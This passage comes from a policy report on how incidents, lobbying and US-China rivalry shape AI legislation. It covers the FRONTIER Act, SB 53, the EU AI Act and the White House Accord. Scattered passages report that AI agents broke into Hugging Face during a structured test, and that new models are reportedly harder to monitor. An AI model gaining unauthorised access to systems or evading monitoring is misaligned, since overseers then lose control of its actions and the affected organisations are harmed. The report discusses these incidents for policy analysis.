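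The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors gave as a reason for it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

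The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10^26 operations, which officials could adjust, and duties that increase with the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents. The largest would also have to hire licensed independent auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In June the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to do something similar.

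Other bills followed, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. Two more proposals would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills of all kinds had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November.

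The White House chose an agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to put controls on their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they also agreed to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The behaviour this clause rules out is close to what happened at Hugging Face.

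The accord names no common auditor or shared testing method. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of making some provisions law later. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing".

### One set of incidents, several responses

Every government learned of the Hugging Face attack at about the same time, which makes it useful for comparing their responses. Anthropic also disclosed safety incidents that summer. If shocks alone led to regulation, governments should have moved in roughly the same direction. The table shows how governments had responded to the summer's incidents by the end of November 2026.

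| Government | Type of response | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | New binding rule | None passed; the FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act remained bills |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary agreement | White House Accord, September |
| United States (Congress) | Inquiries | Incoming committee chairs promised investigations of technology companies |
| EU | Enforcement of an existing rule | The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information under the AI Act |
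| Britain, Australia, China | Not established | Britain's testing scheme and China's main AI measures predate the incidents |

The Commission already had powers over general-purpose models, so it could start by asking questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

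The EU's response therefore had legal force and the American one did not. Past legislation determined what each government could do quickly. The EU had passed its law in 2024, while members of Congress were still arguing about whether to have one. Because the EU's law came before the 2026 attack, the difference in legal force doesn't show that Europeans were more alarmed by it.

The responses of Britain, Australia and China are less clear. The search by Schwab and colleagues ended nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and left out China. Lists of statutes would also miss a private request to a laboratory or a confidential investigation, so the lack of a new law isn't evidence that these governments did nothing.

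Congress also made a smaller change in November, when more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its chairs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for the caucus to assess the causes of future incidents and inform Congress's response. If this works, the attribution and attention steps should go faster after the next incident.

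### What would have happened anyway?

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, though it looks like a response to the Hugging Face incident because its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Pillsbury notes that a bipartisan draft of a federal framework came out in the same week as Trump's executive order. In statements quoted by Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors cite the speed of AI progress and the need for clear rules, but don't name any incident. In their summary, the lawmakers also mention avoiding a patchwork of state regulations.

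The bill's main ideas are older still. Utah's failed bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Similar duties took effect in California in January. Somebody would probably have introduced a bill like the FRONTIER Act in 2026 even without the Hugging Face attack.

The incident may have influenced later changes to the bill. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that this version would expand incident reporting. But the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and the election may explain these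 changes equally well.

The incidents are more likely to have been necessary for the AI Kill Switch Act, since its sponsors cited them. But much of the bill was probably written before OpenAI's disclosure, because two days is very little time to draft coverage tests, reporting deadlines and a scale of fines. That would fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window and explain why the bill matches the incident so poorly.

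The White House Accord probably depended on the incidents too. The administration had designed a voluntary scheme in June and could have stopped there. Two months after the attack, it got the companies to accept outside auditors and a clause on unauthorised access. We have no direct evidence of what the signatories would have done without the incidents, but it is hard to see why they would have singled out unintended hacking in a one-page document if models hadn't just done it.

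None of this amounts to a lasting binding rule. The EU, South Korea, California and New York had all adopted their statutes before April 2026. Illinois approved SB 315 during 2026, so the shocks could have influenced it. Its distinctive requirement, third-party evaluation, had already appeared in drafts of the California and New York laws, so the idea didn't come from either shock, though the votes for it might have. The June directive is the clearest case of a binding measure that needed new capabilities, but it lasted 18 days and applied to one company.

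Four months is a short time for legislation. The EU took about three years to turn the proposed AI Act into law, and California needed a second attempt after a veto. The record to December 2026 is good evidence that shocks change attention and timing, but weak evidence about whether they will eventually lead Congress to pass a binding rule.

### DeepSeek and the opposite lesson

An alarming event can also lead people to argue for less regulation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American models on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek also reported unusually low training costs for R1's base model.

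People in the United States drew different policy conclusions from DeepSeek's release. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrowing and asked for relief from state AI laws. It argued that rules that slow American developers help a competitor that is already close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the release made controls on exporting advanced chips to China more important. He said DeepSeek had few enough chips for the controls to matter, and that letting it buy more would close the gap. Critics of the controls replied that DeepSeek had succeeded in spite of them.

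These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can loosen rules for its own developers while tightening export controls. OpenAI also supported export controls. But the event alone didn't determine which kind of rule should change or in which direction, because that depended on whether officials thought the main danger was the models themselves or another country having better ones.

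DeepSeek is a poor explanation for the largest loosening of that period, Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that same day, and it had not yet caused any alarm in Washington. DeepSeek could have contributed to Commerce's decision, announced in May 2025, to drop Biden's last set of AI export controls. The department's stated reason, quoted by Just Security, was that the controls would have "stifled American innovation".

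The Hugging Face attack can also be cited as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the company's response to it can be cited as a reason for fewer. Clubic reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in, proprietary Western models couldn't help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could download and run on its own machines.

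### Why fast progress can delay a rule

New capabilities can also undermine existing rules. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why legislators found training compute an attractive basis for rules. For several years, developers improved models mainly by using more compute and text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Few companies could afford this, and regulators could identify them by their chips and energy use. Researchers could also roughly predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it.

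Caputo saw signs in early 2025 that this approach was running into limits. He cites one estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, 20 times the roughly 15 trillion that leading models were training on. Developers usually increase model size in proportion to the data, and compute depends on the product of the two, so the text would run out after roughly a 400-fold increase in compute. He reported that some companies were already disappointed with their largest training runs and were turning to "reasoning", which uses extra computation when a model answers. Training thresholds don't count that computation.

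The warning was partly premature, because developers later trained models with more than 10^26 operations and thresholds still catch the largest of them. Caputo's point about vocabulary has held up better. The AI Act regulates "models", but he expected systems and agents to become important sources of risk. In the July attack, agents with software tools took a large number of actions, and their freedom to act mattered as well as the models' training.

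Executive Order 14409 measures cyber capability directly, which keeps its test up to date. But the benchmark is classified, and Slaughter and May warns that developers may have little idea where the threshold lies. A company can work out a model's training compute in advance, but not its score on a classified benchmark. The FRONTIER Act keeps a compute threshold and would let officials change it, which is easier for companies to follow but depends on officials updating the threshold as models change.

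Rapid change also gives legislators a defensible reason to wait. Leicht argued in 2024 that rules for future dangers bring paperwork and restrictions immediately, while voters see no benefit until much later. He also believed that some advocates had given policymakers too urgent an impression of AI-assisted biological weapons, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models of the time posed a limited risk. He advised building expert government institutions first and pushing for binding rules once the dangers were more tangible.

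Delaying a rule makes sense only if the benefits of waiting outweigh the added risk of an accident. Suppose a year's delay would produce a better rule and save $1 billion, and the accident the rule is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the rule would have reduced the chance of that accident during the year by less than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely, so people who agree about the technology can still disagree about when to legislate.

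Leicht expected smaller harms to raise awareness before serious ones arrived, and the Hugging Face attack in July did that. It gave Congress a real incident to discuss, which supporters of earlier bills had lacked. But legislators can still argue for delay by asking whether a bill drafted around that attack would cover the next one. Caputo writes that Britain's government had promised a frontier AI bill for 2025. The country still had no such law in late 2026.

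## How do commercial interests shape the rules?

Commercial interests can affect a rule in at least three ways. A government may hope that light rules will bring investment and jobs. Companies may lobby officials or pay for election campaigns. Officials may depend on companies for technical knowledge. Any of these can change what a rule requires, whom it covers or when it starts, even if the rule still becomes law.

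### Investment, lobbying and expertise

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how the hope for investment works as a repeated game. A government regulates what happens inside its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still selling to the same customers. The government can tolerate the move or extend its law to activity abroad. If companies share their gains with the lighter jurisdiction through jobs and exports, that jurisdiction has a reason to keep its rules light. Their example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs.

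Companies can easily move digital work to countries with looser rules. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law was more permissive, and showed the results to Europeans. This doesn't work well against the EU's AI Act. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) explains that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is. A developer can still threaten to keep a model out of Europe, and a government can still hope that a gentler law will help a local start-up. Such a government can exempt small companies or set a later start date instead of abandoning the law.

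Lobbyists usually try to change a bill's wording. They can ask for a narrower definition, a higher compute threshold or a smaller fine, and few voters will notice because the bill keeps its name and purpose. Campaign money influences laws less directly, by changing who holds office or what legislators fear.

Governments' dependence on company expertise is harder to see because officials often ask for the help. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures can't gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules require, so the largest companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law, and pass few new statutes. But a government can also respond by hiring its own experts, as Britain did when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

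*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is also sceptical of a central AI regulator but disagrees about who is likely to put pressure on it. The paper says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It predicts pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. If this is right, some commercial pressure will be for stricter AI rules.

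### The EU's fight over foundation models

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models to the AI Act. In November, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Reuters, in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Despite the word "mandatory", the codes would bind only companies that signed up to them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

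In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes much of this resistance to two European start-ups. France's Mistral AI had put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations. He had helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness. Aleph Alpha put similar pressure on the German government. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also travelled to Europe to meet officials, but Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that the two start-ups had the decisive influence.

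The timing and the personal connections make this plausible. But Italy joined the proposal although neither start-up was Italian, so governments that wanted a European AI industry may not have needed much persuading. The group's evidence of access is also inconsistent. In December 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reported in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry, while its March 2024 figure was 78 per cent. Both figures are high, but neither shows what officials did differently after the meetings.

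The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties in the Act's current two layers, with some exemptions for open models. Chun and colleagues report that the threshold of 10^25 operations was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with Parliament and the Commission on opposite sides. Training a mid-sized model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the lower threshold would have covered it, but the adopted one does not.

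Before Parliament's final vote, Corporate Europe Observatory and two other watchdogs complained that the Act largely exempted general-purpose AI. The complaint is roughly fair for models below the threshold, whose developers have few duties, but wrong for models above it, whose developers face legal duties and fines that the three governments had wanted to avoid, at least initially. The governments had preferred a code to binding duties. Companies can now follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the binding duties.

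Companies then lobbied over the Code itself. In a confidential lobby paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl found that large companies had structural advantages from early in the drafting. Birhane, Angius and colleagues write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that successive drafts became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. The changes still didn't give Meta everything it wanted, and it refused to sign the final version, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

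### Why the Digital Omnibus delayed only some duties

In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, due to start that August, and the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, due a year later. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that moved most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models had started on time, and the Omnibus left them in place.

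The companies had asked for both delays and got one, so lobbying alone can't explain the result. Part of the explanation is that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies with high-risk systems were supposed to rely on. The Commission gave this as its main reason for delaying the rules on those systems. Developers of general-purpose models had no comparable reason for a delay, because the Commission had published their Code of Practice in July 2025.

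The order of events also mattered. By November 2025 the duties on general-purpose models had applied for three months, so delaying them would have meant suspending a law in force. Companies that had already signed the Code would also have gained less from a delay than those that had not signed.

The two sets of duties also fall on different companies. Banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe face the high-risk duties, while the strictest duties on general-purpose models fall on a few developers, most of them American. The Commission had promised to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, as Corporate Europe Observatory notes. Delaying the high-risk rules would please more European businesses than delaying the rules on general-purpose models. No official gave this as a reason for the delay, and the missing standards might have been reason enough. The Omnibus shows at most that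 companies got what they asked for where officials also had an administrative reason to agree.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, and Chun and colleagues count ten major revisions before it passed. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Legislators did both in late amendments. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

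Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests that he was also considering investment.

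A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required; large developers must publish it |
| Care to prevent catastrophic harm | Legal duty, with a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | Dropped; large developers disclose any use of outside evaluators |
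| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute for a first violation, 30 per cent for later ones | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 keeps the main feature that Newsom criticised in SB 1047. It selects models by training compute and gives the heaviest duties to the largest companies, regardless of how customers use the models. His stated objection therefore doesn't explain why he signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047. The bills differ much more in what they require than in which models they cover. Legislators kept the duties to write, publish and report, but dropped those that could stop a release or require an outsider to approve a company's work. They also reduced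 the penalty. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation was at least $10 million because of the bill's $100 million cost floor.

Companies had fought hardest over liability and control of releases, so the final text of SB 53 is consistent with their opposition having had an effect. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a federal testing agreement. The law lets the state accept federal incident reporting in place of its own, which is a small part of what OpenAI wanted.

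But the text is also close to what independent advisers recommended. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report emphasised transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. SB 53 cites that report. Having lost once, Wiener also had good reason to write a bill the governor would sign. The lack of required audits is the detail that most suggests industry influence. The experts favoured outside evaluation and an early version of SB 53 required it, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

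Expert advice isn't always separate from company influence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, also helped lead Newsom's group. This makes it harder to treat the group's report as entirely separate from industry influence, although an affiliation doesn't make advice wrong and many researchers without one also favour transparency.

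### What studies of influence have measured

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts who follow lobbying closely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held the interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans working in government, research or civil society, and excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

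Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, for example when companies present voluntary commitments as the natural model for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence on academic research in 10, and control over what officials know in 9. Only four named donations and gifts as important at the time. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

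Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about weak or absent rules, rather than the strict rules designed to keep rivals out that Stigler's account warns of. These are informed impressions, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before any US state had a frontier AI law.

News coverage looks more alarming, but is hard to measure. Birhane and colleagues sorted the ways companies can capture regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Two people read each article independently. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

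The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The study counts a government's use of industry arguments as a mechanism of capture, which is too broad because an argument can benefit a company and still be right. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

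*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested the suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. The researchers collected 13,698 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, very short comments and other unsuitable files. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

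Government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave the formal legal argument to their associations.

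Tran and colleagues also counted how often organisations cited their own work. Of all these self-citations, 54.8 per cent came from 38 commenters, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. If heavy self-citation is a way of steering regulators, civil society groups and universities do it as well as companies.

These results count against one form of capture in one channel. The study has no data on what agencies decided, so it can't test whether comments changed anything, and a company with private access to officials may not need to cite sources in its comments. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Legislatures and presidents made most of the rules discussed here, and companies influence them by means other than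 public comments.

### Money in lobbying and elections

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to an analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, according to federal disclosures. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, but this covers everything it lobbied on, from privacy to tax. The disclosures list the bills and subjects on which a company lobbied, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each bill.

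Companies and their leaders also put much larger sums into the 2026 elections, and not all on the same side. Birhane and colleagues describe Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a single national framework for AI and announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

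These amounts don't show how much influence anyone bought. Companies spend most when a bill threatens them, which can make effective lobbying look useless. Suppose companies ignore bills with a 10 per cent chance of passing and spend heavily against bills that would otherwise have an 80 per cent chance, cutting it to 40 per cent. An analyst who compares the two groups might conclude that lobbying against a bill helps it, because 40 per cent of the heavily opposed bills pass, against 10 per cent of the others.

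Spending figures can also overstate influence, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them. They can miss influence too. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. If an official dropped a bill after hearing such a promise, spending records would not show it.

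Dated drafts are better evidence, especially alongside letters that show who asked for which change. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 and the amendments that followed are fairly close to this kind of evidence. But other critics had raised some of the same objections, and legislators might have been responding to those critics instead.

### Why some laboratories asked for binding rules

In September 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, called for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic had already supported a binding state law. Companies usually resist regulation of their own products, so their support for binding rules needs explaining.

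AI companies that support regulation may be worried about the risks. A developer that delays a model for three months of extra testing could lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If a law requires everyone to do the testing, a careful developer gives up much less. OpenAI also had recent experience of the danger, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies sincerely put public safety first. But the researchers note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company also has reason to sound responsible after an embarrassing accident.

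A simpler explanation is that large developers want one national rule. A large developer has to prepare for different reporting deadlines in California and New York and for third-party evaluation in Illinois. A federal law that overrides these state requirements would spare it from dealing with the differences, and might also remove the strictest duties. The FRONTIER Act as first introduced would have done much of this.

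Critics often suspect a third motive, to burden smaller competitors. Dickinson warns that rules for a new technology tend to entrench established companies. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of revenue from a company earning $500 million but 0.025 per cent from one earning $20 billion. But California's law and the FRONTIER Act both put their heavier duties on larger developers.

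Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said that developers had little to protect because they had yet to turn their models into successful businesses, which was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. A former congressional staffer suggested a milder motive, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that their competitors have to pay for it too. This fits SB 53 well, since the major developers had already published safety frameworks.

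The explanations predict different positions on particular clauses, so a company's choices can help to tell them apart.

| Motive | What the company would support | What the company would oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Outside audits and powers to delay its own releases | Exceptions that leave dangerous models uncovered |
| One national rule | A federal law that overrides state laws | A federal law that lets stricter state laws stand |
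| Advantage over smaller rivals | The same costly duties for every developer | Exemptions based on revenue or training cost |

Anthropic backed SB 53, a state law, before any federal one existed, which suggests that uniformity was not its overriding aim. Its support is little evidence of concern about risk, since the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. OpenAI seems to have cared more about uniformity. It asked for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks that summer, and called for national rules in 2026. Neither company's record gives much support to the theory about smaller rivals, at least for laws that exempt them.

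The FRONTIER Act would be a harder test of whether AI companies are concerned about risk. The audits it would require and the power it would give the commerce secretary to suspend a model could both cost the largest developers a lot of money. A company gives up very little by publicly supporting the bill as a whole, so what its lobbyists say in private about these two clauses would be much better evidence of how concerned it is.

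## Does rivalry between states weaken the rules?

A government may regulate its own AI developers lightly even if no company asks it to. If officials believe that the country with the best AI will gain a military and economic advantage, they have a reason to avoid rules that slow their developers down. People make this argument most often about the United States and China. It doesn't predict very well which of them regulates, because the US federal government has no frontier AI statute and China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

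### The race argument

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". People who fear AI make this argument too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI could soon pose grave threats to national security, but that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting policy of winning the race now and writing the rules later. He argues that it makes sense only if a short head start turns into a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to a country's security than hasty releases take away.

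Proponents have reasons to expect a lasting lead. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, US export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and customers who have built their software around one model are reluctant to switch. Abiri replies that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from rival models, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

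However, a narrow lead can be used to argue for or against regulation. If China is only months behind, a few months gained by deregulating won't last, as Abiri says, but a regulatory delay of the same length could be enough to lose the lead. Which matters more depends on whether the first country to reach some level of capability gains an advantage that the second can't undo, and comparing chatbots can't show whether it does.

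Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow developers comes mostly from other industries. After a 1992 law reformed drug reviews in the United States, the median review time eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A better-run regulator can work faster, but ten months would still be a very long wait for an AI developer. Abiri also reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its Ernie chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. He uses the case to show that Chinese developers face rules too, but it also shows that an approval process can delay a developer by months.

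How much a rule hurts a developer's competitive position depends on what it requires. If a developer is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival, a 30-day government review before each release would use up about a sixth of that lead. Publishing a safety framework, or reporting an incident within 15 days, takes staff time but doesn't delay a release. The argument that regulation helps foreign rivals catch up is therefore weak against a law like California's SB 53 and stronger against its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, which would have banned some releases.

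The claim about security is the hardest to test. Proponents say that the country that leads in AI gains an advantage in intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military planning, and that this advantage compounds. Abiri answers that capabilities leak, so a country that rushes gives its adversaries the same dangerous tools a few months later. But safety rules at home would not stop a rival from developing those tools independently.

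The argument is also convenient for people who oppose rules for other reasons. Companies can profit from it even if they sincerely believe it. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, partly on national security grounds.

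One test of sincerity is whether people who make the argument will give something up to stay ahead of China. The Trump administration has allowed sales of advanced chips to China in return for a share of the profits. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls this inconsistent with the administration's own plan for winning the race.

### A game with two states

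Simple game theory shows how two states could both end up with lax rules that neither wants. Suppose states A and B each choose strict or lax rules. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from lax ones. If B is lax, A gets 0 from strict rules and 1 from lax ones. A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both choose lax rules and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

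Now suppose a lone lax state also risks an accident that would harm its own people, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If B is strict, A now does better with strict rules (3 against 2). If B is lax, A still does better with lax rules (1 against 0). It is now an equilibrium for both states to be strict, meaning that neither would gain by changing its choice alone. It is still an equilibrium for both to be lax.

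Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, strict rules give A an average payoff of 3*p*, and lax rules give it 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Strict rules are better for A when *p* is more than one half.

The two versions need different remedies. With the original payoffs, each state would gain by breaking a promise to be strict, so an agreement would need penalties. With the lower payoff, a state that expects the other to keep its promise has no reason to break its own, so the states might need only good information about each other's rules.

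The game also assumes that each state chooses only once. If they choose every year and can see each other's choices, both can stay strict even with the original payoffs. A state that turns lax gains 1 in the first year, but loses 2 in every later year if the other responds by turning lax for good. Staying strict is therefore worthwhile as long as each state values next year at least a third as much as this year. This no longer holds if the first state to pull ahead wins permanently, because its rival can no longer punish it. Much of the race argument therefore depends on the claim that a lead will last.

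The payoffs are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. An accident in a lax state could also harm its strict neighbour, which would make strict rules less attractive to a state that expects the other to be lax. Two lax states would probably have more accidents than one. If those accidents pushed their payoff below 0, and a strict state facing a lax one still got 0, strict rules would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

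Real governments can also choose which duties to impose, and some of their laws bind foreign companies. The game leaves out companies, courts and elections, so it doesn't cover a country that changes its rules because a new president has taken office.

### The American record

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of models above a compute threshold to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later, the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

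Rivalry with China can't by itself explain why Biden issued the order and Trump revoked it, because Biden also said that America, not China, had to lead in AI, and his administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China from 2022. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and did not mention China in that passage.

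A week after Trump revoked Biden's order, his AI adviser David Sacks used the rivalry with China to defend the decision, citing DeepSeek's new model as evidence that Trump had been right. Sacks wrote in a post that the order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not". In fact, China already had binding rules on generative AI.

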